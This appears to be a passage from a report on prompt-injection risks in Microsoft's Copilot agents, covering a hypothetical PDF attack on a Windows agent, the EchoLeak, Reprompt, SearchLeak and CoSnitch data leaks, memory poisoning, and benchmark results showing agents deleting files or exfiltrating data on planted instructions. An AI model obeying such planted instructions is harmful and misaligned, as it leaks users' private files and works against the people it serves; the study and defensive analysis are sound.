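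An attack could begin with a task that Microsoft suggests. Suppose a tester asks Copilot to organise the Downloads folder, which contains a stranger's PDF with hidden instructions. The agent opens the PDF to decide where it belongs. If the model follows the instructions, it can look for a tax return in Documents, which it can also access. Copilot Actions could also use web applications, so it might then upload the tax return to a site that the attacker controls. The separate account would keep the agent away from the user's browser cookies, but every step of this attack uses access that the agent is supposed to have.

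The news site Windows Latest (2025) asked why Microsoft was trying this out on Windows 11 if agents were risky enough to need separate accounts and isolated sessions. The precautions are a poor argument against the feature, because an agent that runs in the user's own account, as many programs do, is more dangerous than one with its own account. The question about timing is harder to dismiss. Microsoft said in October that the agent would make mistakes and that only "real-world testing" would show how to improve it. That is reasonable if the testers are volunteers who understand the risk. An early version of the support page, which Brink copied in *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, advised people to turn the setting on only if they understood its security implications, but one Windows user in the discussion under Brink's tutorial wondered what "agent" and "agentic"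 meant.

### Whether approval prompts protect anyone

Approval prompts make the user responsible for stopping an attack, and users who see many prompts tend to click through them. If the agent then leaks a file, the company can point out that the user agreed. This criticism is only partly fair to Copilot Actions, which had other protections, but Microsoft's wording does much to support it.

Microsoft wrote that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" when a task involved sensitive actions or important decisions, which did not commit it to asking every time. Neither of the October posts listed the steps that counted as sensitive. If the AI model determines when approval is needed, a planted instruction could cause it to treat uploading a tax return as routine.

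Microsoft said that Windows would always ask the user for approval "on the first occurrence" when an agent sought access to files or other sensitive resources. Asking only once reduces the number of prompts, but the prompt can come too early to stop an injection. For example, a user might grant access on Monday so that Copilot can sort some photos. When Copilot opens the stranger's PDF on Thursday, Windows does not ask again because the agent already has permission. Asking every time would give the user another chance to refuse on Thursday, but the user could tire of so many prompts. Each prompt would still show only that Copilot was requesting access to the user's folders, which the user would expect after asking it to tidy them.

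The best evidence on how people answer such prompts is Anthropic's later study, in which most of the paid testers allowed a plainly dangerous command. People might be more careful when their own files are at risk. But the danger in that study was visible in the command, whereas a request for access to Documents looks the same whether or not an attacker is behind it.

Microsoft responded that users would stay in control. It promised that Copilot Actions would be off by default, and that users could watch each step and pause it, take control or disable it at any time. But people use an agent so that they don't have to watch. In the same announcement, Microsoft told users that they could "focus on other tasks" while Copilot worked, and a month later it asked people testing the agents to "please monitor their work closely". Users can't do both for long, and checking every few minutes would not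 help much because an agent can upload a file in seconds.

The agent's separate account is the stronger part of Microsoft's answer, because its permissions keep the agent away from files that Windows has not shared with it, even if the user approves every prompt. How much this protects people depends on how many files Windows shares.

### The folder consent rule of December 2025

According to the early instructions that Brink copied, the main setting at first also gave agents read and write access to the six folders when they needed it. Testers could remove that access only by turning the whole setting off.

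Microsoft changed the rule in newer test builds in December, and Windows now asks for consent when an agent requests files from these folders. Each agent has its own page in Settings, where the user can always allow access, have Windows ask every time, or never allow it. Mills (2026) notes in *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access* that permission for one agent does not carry over to another. A user can therefore give Copilot access to their folders while denying it to a newly installed agent they don't yet trust.

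The consent rule applies only to agents that have a separate account, so Mills overstates it in writing that any AI agent now needs consent before it can access personal files in Windows 11. An AI program that runs as an ordinary app in the user's account already has the user's access to Documents, and Windows does not show the user a consent prompt for it.

The new rule still treats the six folders as one unit. A user who wants help with holiday photos can share Pictures only together with Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music and Videos. This gives the agent access to unrelated private files, such as a tax return, and to Downloads, where a stranger's PDF is most likely to be. Sharing only Pictures would give the agent fewer secrets to leak and fewer chances to read a planted instruction.

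Microsoft describes agents' access to these folders as covering both reading and writing, although summarising a document requires only reading it. An agent that misunderstands a request to summarise some contracts could therefore change or delete them.

Windows could show a tick box for each of the six folders, because each folder has its own access control list. According to Microsoft's support page, agents can also get access to "specific shared folders". The likely advantage of a single question is simplicity, since people who have to make six choices for every agent may stop reading them. But it leaves careful users without a good option. They can refuse and do without the agent's help, or move their private files out of Documents, where most people expect to find them.

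On 19 December, Microsoft added a feature with a similar problem. Copilot Actions for text editing let Insiders ask Copilot aloud to make a paragraph more formal, and showed them the change before making it. This is much less risky than letting an agent work alone in someone's folders, but both features used the same switch in the Copilot app. A tester who turned it on to edit text therefore also got access to the agent for long tasks, unless the separate Windows setting was off.

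Company administrators had better controls. They could turn off the agent workspace or connectors on all their PCs and set a minimum security level for connectors.

### The "agentic OS" backlash

Many of the people who objected to Microsoft's plans that autumn had never used Copilot Actions. On 10 November 2025, a week before the Insider release, Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, posted on X that "Windows is evolving into an agentic OS". The short promotional post, which also mentioned devices, the cloud and AI, got a hostile reception. Gergely Orosz, a former engineering manager at Uber, replied that he saw no reason for software engineers to choose Windows and recommended Mac or Linux. Davuluri later disabled replies, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Executives Discuss How AI Will Change Windows, Programming -- and Society*. PC Gamer's *Windows is evolving into an agentic OS, says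 Windows president* complained that AI was being forced into Windows and predicted that the plans would make Windows more bloated.

According to Neowin's *Windows will be reimagined for the agentic era before Copilot executive leaves*, users wanted Microsoft to fix the basics of Windows before attempting anything so ambitious. Davuluri eventually acknowledged this. Orosz was worried about control over the operating system. Prompt injection was not the main complaint, so the backlash is weak evidence of how secure the agent workspace was, but it does show that many people were already annoyed with Microsoft when it was asking for access to their files.

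In early 2026, Microsoft dropped some planned Copilot integrations in Windows 11, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft pulls back Copilot plans to cut AI clutter across Windows 11*, and said that it often changes or removes previewed features. On 20 March, Davuluri published a commitment to improve the quality of Windows. ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* covered the cuts, and Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026) reported that they were continuing in May. Jacob Andreou, the executive in charge of Copilot, posted about removing it from some places, then deleted the post.

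Microsoft was mostly removing Copilot from places where users found it intrusive, but it did not give up on agents. In April, Windows Latest (2026) described a new way to start them from the taskbar by typing "@" and choosing from a list. The Microsoft 365 app was among the first to support it.

In September 2026, Davuluri was still describing much the same plan in different words. He told GeekWire that people would remain the users of Windows, "but it's also going to add these agentic workloads". His team was working first on the parts of Windows that users rarely see, such as how it identifies agents and limits what they can do. GeekWire said Davuluri had "learned the hard way" not to use the phrase "agentic OS". In the remarks it quotes, he doesn't apologise for the phrase or abandon the idea.

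### What became of Copilot Actions

There is no sign that the local-file version of Copilot Actions reached the general public. Microsoft's guide to Windows security still described it as a preview in April 2026, and so did the support page in June.

In April, Microsoft began replacing the Windows version of the Copilot app with one built from web components that included its own copy of the Edge browser, according to Windows Latest's *New Copilot for Windows 11 includes a full Microsoft Edge package* (2026). In August, it started to merge the consumer app with the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft is finally ending the Copilot app mess* reported that the wider release of the merged app on Windows was due to begin in mid-September.

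The merger also ended Copilot Labs. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, users lose Labs and its experiments when Microsoft moves their account to the new app, a process that began on 18 August 2026. Copilot Actions for local files almost certainly ended as a Labs experiment then, but Microsoft does not mention it by name and offers other programmes for trying early features. The agent workspace is part of Windows, so closing Copilot Labs would not by itself remove it.

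Office Watch's *Microsoft Kills Copilot Podcasts and Labs*, which relies on press reports of an internal memo by Andreou, says that Microsoft dropped Labs because hardly anyone used it and it gave businesses no reason to pay for Copilot. Security therefore does not seem to have been the reason, although this explanation covers Labs as a whole and not Copilot Actions specifically. Microsoft has not published how many people tried Copilot Actions, how often it failed or whether anyone attacked it, so the experiment produced little public evidence about the risks Microsoft had warned about.

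Microsoft was developing other agents by then. Microsoft's *Copilot Tasks* introduced an agent that can browse the web, create documents and send emails, and described it as a shift "from chat to actions". The agent is designed to ask for consent before "meaningful actions" such as spending money or sending a message. This is more specific than the wording for Copilot Actions, but the examples do not include reading a private file. Copilot's ability to work on local files returned in the October 2026 announcement, this time with Microsoft Execution Containers, which Chen reports enforce limits that the agent cannot change.

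## Data leaks found in Microsoft's Copilot products, 2025 and 2026

There is little public evidence about attacks on Copilot Actions, but researchers had more time to study the Copilot products that read data in the cloud. Between June 2025 and August 2026, they published four named attacks that could steal data through those products. Microsoft has fixed the flaws behind all four, and there are no reports of criminals using any of the attacks.

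EchoLeak and SearchLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search an employee's email, Teams chats, calendar, and documents stored in OneDrive and SharePoint. Reprompt and CoSnitch affected the consumer version of Copilot. The scores in the table use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

| Attack and date of publication | Product | What the victim had to do | What could leave | Severity |
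|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 11 June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Use Copilot as usual | Chat history, and any emails or files Copilot had retrieved | Critical, 9.3 |
| Reprompt, 14 January 2026 | Consumer Copilot | Click a link | Personal details and past conversations | Varonis gave no score |
| SearchLeak, 15 June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click a link | Emails, sign-in codes, meeting details, company files | Critical, 6.5 |
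| CoSnitch, 18 August 2026 | Consumer Copilot | Click a link | Connected email, files and calendar, past chats, Copilot's memory | Critical, 8.8 |

### EchoLeak

Aim Security, a start-up that sold protection for AI systems, found the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The attacker only had to send the victim an email containing instructions for Copilot.

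Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the discoverers' own account, that Copilot retrieved the email when the employee asked it a question. Copilot looks for material related to each question, and the researchers wrote their email to seem relevant to many topics. The employee therefore had to use Copilot, but did not have to open the email or click on anything. Goldman, however, writes that Copilot read the email while scanning the inbox in the background.

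The model's input now contained both the email and the employee's private data. The model followed the email's instructions and put some of that data into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data out. Microsoft had anticipated this kind of theft and allowed images only from approved sites, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would pass the request on to their server.

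The attack also got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. Ravia explains that such emails are hard to detect because instructions for an AI model can look just like instructions for a person. A filter that blocked every email containing instructions would be useless in an office, because it would also block harmless ones, such as instructions for a new employee on how to fill in a form.

The attacker could take anything in the model's input at the time. *EchoLeak*, a summary by the start-up's research team, Aim Labs, lists the whole chat history, documents that Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name and organisation. Copilot fetches whatever is relevant to the user's question, so the input may well include something valuable, though not the whole mailbox.

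Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". An email from outside the company should not be able to make the model use the company's internal information unless the user agrees. This principle resembles the rule David C discusses, which ties a model's privileges to the author of the text.

Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman this was "on the (very) high side", partly because the type of flaw was new and Aim had to explain it to the right teams. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found related problems in May. The final fix required nothing from customers, and Microsoft said the flaw had affected none of them.

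It is less clear whether companies could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But Aim Labs writes in its summary that companies could configure Copilot to exclude emails from outside the company.

Microsoft has disclosed other Copilot flaws besides the named attacks. In October 2025, it disclosed another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the same score of 9.3, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). This flaw also required no action by the victim, and Microsoft had no evidence of attacks. More advisories followed in 2026, including Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. These advisories contain a severity rating and a sentence or two of description, so outsiders can learn little about what went wrong.

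### Links that gave Copilot instructions

The data-security company Varonis discovered Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. All three began with a link to a genuine Microsoft website, which made them hard for people and security software to recognise as dangerous. An attacker could include a prompt in a link to Copilot, just as a link to a search engine can include search terms. A single click on the link made Copilot run the prompt as though the user had typed it.

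*Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* (Underhill, 2026), published on 14 January 2026, describes an attack on Copilot called Reprompt. In the steps that Varonis published, Copilot sent the victim's name, location and a summary of their last conversation to the attacker's server, and kept doing so after the victim had closed the tab. Copilot's safeguard against such leaks checked only the first request to an outside address and let repeated requests through.

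Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) also suggests that an attacker could ask Copilot to summarize all the files the victim had opened that day. The published steps do not include Copilot's answer, so they don't show how much it could have revealed about files. Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published it, and Microsoft 365 Copilot was not vulnerable.

Five months later, Varonis showed that a similar link worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page. Articles give different dates because Microsoft published its advisory on 4 June 2026 and Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026) on 15 June. The link made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's software was supposed to make such images harmless, but it did so only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. Bing was on the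 list of approved sites, and attackers could make its servers fetch an address they chose, with the stolen text in it.

In Varonis' example, the stolen text was the subject line of an email that contained a security code. Many websites send such codes to confirm a sign-in or reset a password, so a thief who gets one in time may be able to take over another account. Varonis says the same method could have exposed meeting notes, salary information and any other company data the victim could open.

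SearchLeak's severity ratings appear to conflict. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) labels it "Critical", the highest level on Microsoft's own scale, but gives it a CVSS score of only 6.5. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft's score is lower than EchoLeak's partly because the victim had to click. CVSS also measures a flaw's technical properties, not the value of the data it exposes, so a flaw that exposes a chief executive's mailbox can get the same score as one that exposes unimportant data.

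CoSnitch, which Varonis published on 18 August 2026, was more serious for consumers because it reached the services they had connected to Copilot, which could include Gmail, Google Drive, OneDrive and a calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password, and it could then send such data out using its normal ability to open web pages. The link let a stranger use the permission the user had given Copilot to read their email. Gmail had not malfunctioned, as Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) points out.

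Varonis also found that a web page could change Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a page with hidden instructions, Copilot saved an instruction from the page to its memory and gave the user a normal-looking summary. The instruction applied to later conversations, even after a password change, until the user found and deleted it. In one demonstration, the researchers used a saved instruction to make Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless.

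The researchers found part of the attack by asking Copilot why it was impossible. In its answer, Copilot described an undocumented setting for links and how Microsoft had disabled it, but the setting worked when the researchers tried it.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before it published Reprompt, and says that Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026. For seven months after Microsoft patched Reprompt in January, a link could still make Copilot run a stranger's prompt. The January patch seems to have blocked that particular attack without removing the underlying weakness. Microsoft credits three people with reporting CoSnitch, including one who worked at Microsoft and one at Varonis. If they found it independently, a criminal could probably have found it too.

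Microsoft stated in its advisories for SearchLeak and CoSnitch that nobody had exploited the flaws, and Varonis saw no sign of attacks using CoSnitch. This is hard for anyone else to check because, to a company's security software, Copilot sending stolen data looks much like Copilot opening a web page for a user. Microsoft runs the servers and has the best chance of noticing an attack, but it does not explain in the advisories how it looked for one.

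Aim and Varonis sell products that protect against such attacks, so they had a commercial reason to make their findings sound alarming. Varonis writes, for example, that CoSnitch takes data "from enterprises", although the flaw was in the consumer product and could expose an employer's data only if someone had connected a work account. But Microsoft confirmed the flaws and rated SearchLeak and CoSnitch as critical, so the main findings do not depend on the companies' marketing.

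### Exposure without an attacker

Microsoft 365 Copilot is supposed to show employees only information they already have permission to open. But some permissions are wrong at many companies, so Copilot can still show employees information that should be private.

Suppose a personnel manager saves a spreadsheet of salaries on SharePoint and shares it with two colleagues in the quickest way, by sending them a link that works for everyone in the company. For years nobody else opens the file because nobody else knows it exists. Then an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot what people in their department usually earn. Every permission check works correctly, but Copilot searches everything the employee may open, finds the spreadsheet, and includes the figures in its answer.

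The employee could have found the file with an ordinary search, so Copilot did not create the mistake. But an ordinary search takes the right words and some patience, and most people don't search their employer's servers for things they are not supposed to see. Copilot searches for them and may bring up a private file in reply to an innocent question. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* points out that Copilot's usefulness depends on this broad access.

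Correcting the permissions is the best remedy, but a large company may have millions of files, so Microsoft offers ways to keep Copilot away from sensitive material in the meantime. An administrator can hide a whole SharePoint site from Copilot with Restricted Content Discovery. Companies can also label files and emails, for example as "Confidential", and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025), this kind of policy was still in preview in early 2025, and Microsoft planned to release it generally that June.

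In early 2026, Copilot Chat, the chat feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, summarised emails marked confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite a policy meant to prevent this. Microsoft blamed an error in its code. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes how the policy should have worked. After Microsoft's fix, the author sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an email but could not disclose the contents.

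Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February and was distributing a fix a week later. The fault must have existed before customers could report it, although Knutsson, writing for Fox News, gives 21 January as the day it began. Microsoft did not disclose how long the fault had lasted or how many organisations it affected.

Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The emails were the user's own, so Copilot was not showing employees their colleagues' confidential messages. But TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objects that Microsoft's answer misses the point, because the companies had set the policy to control what the AI could process, regardless of who was asking.

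TechRepublic is right about what customers had asked for. A law firm might have promised a client that no AI system would process certain correspondence, and the fault would have broken that promise even if only the responsible lawyer saw the summary. The policy also helps to limit attacks, so companies had less protection than they thought while the fault lasted. EchoLeak could steal only what was in the model's input, so keeping confidential emails out of it would have kept them from the attacker.

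Sent Items is also an obvious place to test such a policy, since confidential emails people send normally end up there. Office 365 for IT Pros asks how Microsoft had tested the software. Microsoft's access controls still worked, which is some evidence that permissions are more dependable than rules that apply only to Copilot.

### Bans and restrictions

The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot in March 2024, more than a year before Aim published EchoLeak. The House's cybersecurity office was worried about Copilot "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to guidance Axios obtained for *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024). The House removed and blocked Copilot on all its Windows devices. The ban covered the commercial version. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024)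 reported that within a week Catherine Szpindor, the House's Chief Administrative Officer, told staff that the House would review a government version.

The House reversed its position on 17 September 2025. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reports that it would make up to 6,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences available for a year and that its technical staff had been testing the product since June. In FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025), Speaker Mike Johnson presented the move as part of winning "the AI race". A later House hearing record shows that 150 members' offices had licences by the time of the hearing and that the House planned to offer them to every office in January.

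Neither decision is good evidence about the risk of prompt injection. The House had objected to where its data would go, and it could resolve that with a different version of the product and what it called "heightened legal and data protections". Those protections restrict what Microsoft may do with the data, but they would not stop an attack like EchoLeak, which targeted the same kind of workplace product and became public the month the House began its tests.

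On 16 February 2026, the European Parliament told its members that it had disabled built-in AI features on their work devices, according to Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026). Some of these features use the cloud for "tasks that could be handled locally, sending data off the device", according to an internal email quoted in Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*. The Parliament was still working out how much data the features shared. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* describes the measure as temporary.

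The Parliament would not tell Politico which features it had disabled, so it is wrong to call this a ban on Copilot. In its email, the Parliament gave unnecessary use of the cloud as its reason, not the confidential emails that were the subject of many reports that week. Microsoft could partly address that complaint by running more of Copilot's AI models on the PC.

### What applies to files on a PC

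All four attacks used cloud services, but the weakness they exploited does not depend on where the files are. A Copilot that reads a tax return and a stranger's PDF on a PC has the same weakness as one that reads a company report and a stranger's email. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison considered EchoLeak another example of the lethal trifecta and had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products.

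An attacker may find it harder to get instructions onto a PC than into an inbox, because anyone can email a company address, but a malicious PDF usually reaches the Downloads folder only if the user saves it. This protection disappears if Copilot also reads the user's email or opens web pages during the same task.

Reprompt and CoSnitch are the most relevant to the October 2026 plan because they affected the consumer product. If a link could start a prompt in a version of Copilot that can read local files, one click might expose those files as well. Microsoft could prevent this by having Copilot show the prompt and wait for the user to press Enter, although some users would press it without reading. The memory flaw would also be more dangerous, because an instruction saved while Copilot summarised a web page could take effect weeks later, when the user asked Copilot to sort their documents.

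Other parts of the attacks would not transfer directly to an agent on a PC. EchoLeak and SearchLeak got data out through gaps in the rules for Microsoft's web pages, but a PC agent might send data in quite different ways, such as through a browser or an email program. Windows can block some of these with network rules that apply whatever the model does.

Oversharing is mainly a problem for organisations, since most files on a home PC belong to the person using it. The closest equivalent at home is giving Copilot access to all of one's documents for a task that requires only a few. Home users also have no administrator to label their files as confidential, so a policy that depends on such labels, like the one that failed in 2026, would not protect those files.

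Microsoft fixed these cloud flaws on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. It could do the same for the parts of Copilot that stay in the cloud. A flaw in Windows or in software on the PC could take longer to fix, because each machine would need an update and some people postpone updates for weeks.

The four attacks mainly involved reading and sending data. CoSnitch could alter Copilot's memory, but none of the researchers demonstrated deleting or overwriting a victim's files. The attacks are strong evidence that Copilot products can leak private data, but they provide little evidence about how much damage an agent might do when allowed to make changes.

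## Tests and accidents involving agents that use a computer

Researchers have also tested whether attackers can make an agent delete or change files. They used agents that control a mouse, keyboard or command line, on virtual machines containing invented files. Some users have lost real files to such agents without any attacker involved.

### The first desktop tests

Two sets of tests from 2025 use OSWorld, a virtual PC on which researchers measure how well agents do everyday tasks. OS-Harm, by Kuntz and colleagues, has 150 tasks that cover harmful user requests, prompt injection, and harmful mistakes that the agent makes by itself. A language model judges whether the agent behaved badly. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) object that an injection could fool this judge as well as the agent. Their tests use scripts to check what happened on the machine, for example whether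 a file is gone.

Liao and colleagues gave each agent an Ubuntu Linux desktop and copies of a forum, a workplace chat and a file-sharing site. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to install a program by following advice on the forum. An attacker has posted a comment there claiming that the installation only works after another step, such as deleting a system folder. The attacker can write only where ordinary users can.

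The researchers combined nine tasks with 24 attacks and made four versions of each combination, for a total of 864 cases. They ran every case three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. They usually started the agent on the page with the injection, because some agents got lost on the way there. Attacks succeeded in 66.2 per cent of cases against GPT-4o, 42.9 per cent against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.6 per cent against Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent.

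Operator did best because it asked the user to confirm critical actions and paused when it suspected an injection. The researchers assumed the user would then stop the attack. When they assumed the user would approve everything, the rate rose to 30.9 per cent. The higher figure may be closer to real life, because few testers refused in Anthropic's approval study.

The agents were better at causing damage than at stealing data. Deleting a folder takes one command, while stealing a file requires the agent to find, copy and upload it. No agent completed a theft through the forum or the file-sharing site, although GPT-4o attempted one in 88 per cent of the forum cases. The agents' limited ability therefore partly protected users, but that protection has since weakened. In 2026, the researchers added newer models to a test of 50 high-risk cases in which the agent had to do the whole task from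 the start. Attacks worked in 38 of 46 cases against Claude Opus 4.5 (83 per cent) and in 25 of 50 against Opus 4.6, which detected the injection in the other 25. The test used the cases that had worked best against earlier agents, so the rates would be lower in an average sample.

Extra defences helped little in the same 50 cases. The better of two detection tools caught 30 per cent of the injections. Attacks on two agents still succeeded near 50 per cent of the time when the agents were given a written warning. A model that Meta had trained to ignore instructions in data still followed them about half the time.

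### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. This makes the defence look stronger than it is, because its designers have usually seen similar attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could change their approach. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

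Researchers used software that proposed an attack, observed how the defended model reacted, then revised the attack and tried again. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time, although the success rates originally reported for attackers had been near zero for most of them.

One of the defences tested was Spotlighting, developed by Microsoft researchers, which uses special markers to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. For Meta's specially trained model, the rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Of four filters that scan text for injections, three let through over 90 per cent of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71 per cent.

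The filters struggle because an injection can pass for an instruction to a person, as the EchoLeak email could. One injection that beat a filter was worded as a new company policy requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to log the change by deleting a certain tracking file.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the software attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score. Someone who emails a PDF to a stranger gets no such feedback, but could buy a PC with the same assistant and practise on it first, which is harder to do with a company's private system. Human contestants also did well with little information. In a selected group of scenarios, they together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

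All 12 defences are designed to stop the model from following an attacker's instructions or to detect when it has. None of them limits which files an agent can open or where it can send data, so their failure is little evidence about whether sandboxes work. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

### Results for current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, cites this research and agrees that fixed lists can give a false sense of security. Anthropic therefore used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Shade first learns from attacking earlier Claude models in the test scenarios, then gets 200 attempts at each scenario against the new model.

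Anthropic ran each test with and without its safeguards against injection. In the desktop and coding tests, the safeguards were probes that check a tool's output before the model acts on it. The browser test used auto mode, which also checks the agent's actions.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Cases | Successful attacks without safeguards | Successful attacks with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, Shade | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
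| Coding, Shade | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.3% of attempts, in 31 scenarios | 2.1% of attempts, in 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.9% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.8% of attempts, in 36 scenarios |
| Browser, attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.6% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | None |

The desktop result is the most relevant to Copilot, and it is very good, as only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. In February 2026, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on a desktop succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Even if the two tests were not identical, that is a large improvement in seven months.

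In the coding tests, a better attacker raised the attack success rate from 9 to 57 per cent against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports results from the stronger attacker only for coding, so the desktop figure could also rise when someone builds a better attacker for desktops. Anthropic says these tests are harsher than reality, because real attackers don't know exactly what system they are targeting and risk discovery each time they try.

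The stronger attacker succeeded only when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's software can make this switch when it flags a request as possibly involving hacking or dangerous biology. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An assistant is therefore only as resistant as the weakest model that may read the file. In Microsoft's hybrid intelligence, a good result for a model in the cloud would not apply to one on the PC.

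Gray Swan also works with British and American government institutes to run a benchmark of 37 scenarios. Its attacks come from public competitions like those described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 per cent chance of success against Fable 5.1 overall, and a 4.1 per cent chance in desktop tasks. The chance was 9.2 per cent against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 per cent against most of the others. Anthropic turned off its special injection safeguards for this test but left its general ones on.

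Comparisons like this need care. Attacks from a competition work best on the models the contestants targeted, so Anthropic left those models out. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Shade test using 85 recorded agent runs. It warns against comparing its results across models, partly because Shade learned its attacks on Claude. The benchmark also changes. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September, Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the model's rate was 4.8 per cent.

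A newer or larger model is not always harder to compromise. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, covers 19 models from several developers. Without added defences, attackers compromised 19.6 per cent of runs on average. They compromised 26.3 per cent of runs with GPT-5 and 12.6 per cent with the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4 per cent with the small GPT-5-Nano.

Since the September tests, Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 and, in November, Claude Fable 5.2. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test. OpenAI, like David C, has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

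### How small risks add up

Even a 1 per cent success rate matters when an agent opens many documents, and an agent that sorts a Downloads folder may open a hundred in one task. If all 100 are hostile and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of taking over the agent, the chance that they all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63 per cent.

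An attack that has failed or succeeded against a particular model will often do so again, so repeated attempts are not independent. In Anthropic's desktop test of Claude Fable 5 (the model before 5.1), 2.5 per cent of attempts succeeded when the model had no safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, 200 per scenario would have broken through in more than 99 per cent of scenarios. Shade broke through in only 6 of 14, because the successes were concentrated in the scenarios where the model was weak.

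For one user, this clustering makes the 63 per cent figure too high. If an attack either always works or never does, a hundred copies of the same document are no more dangerous than one. But the attacker can send that document to a million people, and if it works on one PC, it will probably work on many others with the same software. An attacker who learns from each failure can also succeed more often than the simple calculation suggests.

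The other unrealistic assumption is that every document is hostile. Most files in a Downloads folder are invoices, tickets, manuals and photos. If one document in 10,000 contained an attack, and each attack had a 1 per cent chance of working, a user whose agent read 100 documents would face a risk of about 1 in 10,000. Among a million such users, there would still be around 100 victims. The share of documents containing attacks is invented for this example, and nobody knows the true one. It would probably rise if agents became common, because attackers would earn more by planting instructions.

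*AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, similarly argues that attacks with moderate success rates become a serious risk as agents act more often. A user whose agent automatically reads every new file therefore faces a greater risk than one who asks for help with one PDF a month, even with the same model.

### Files that agents deleted by mistake

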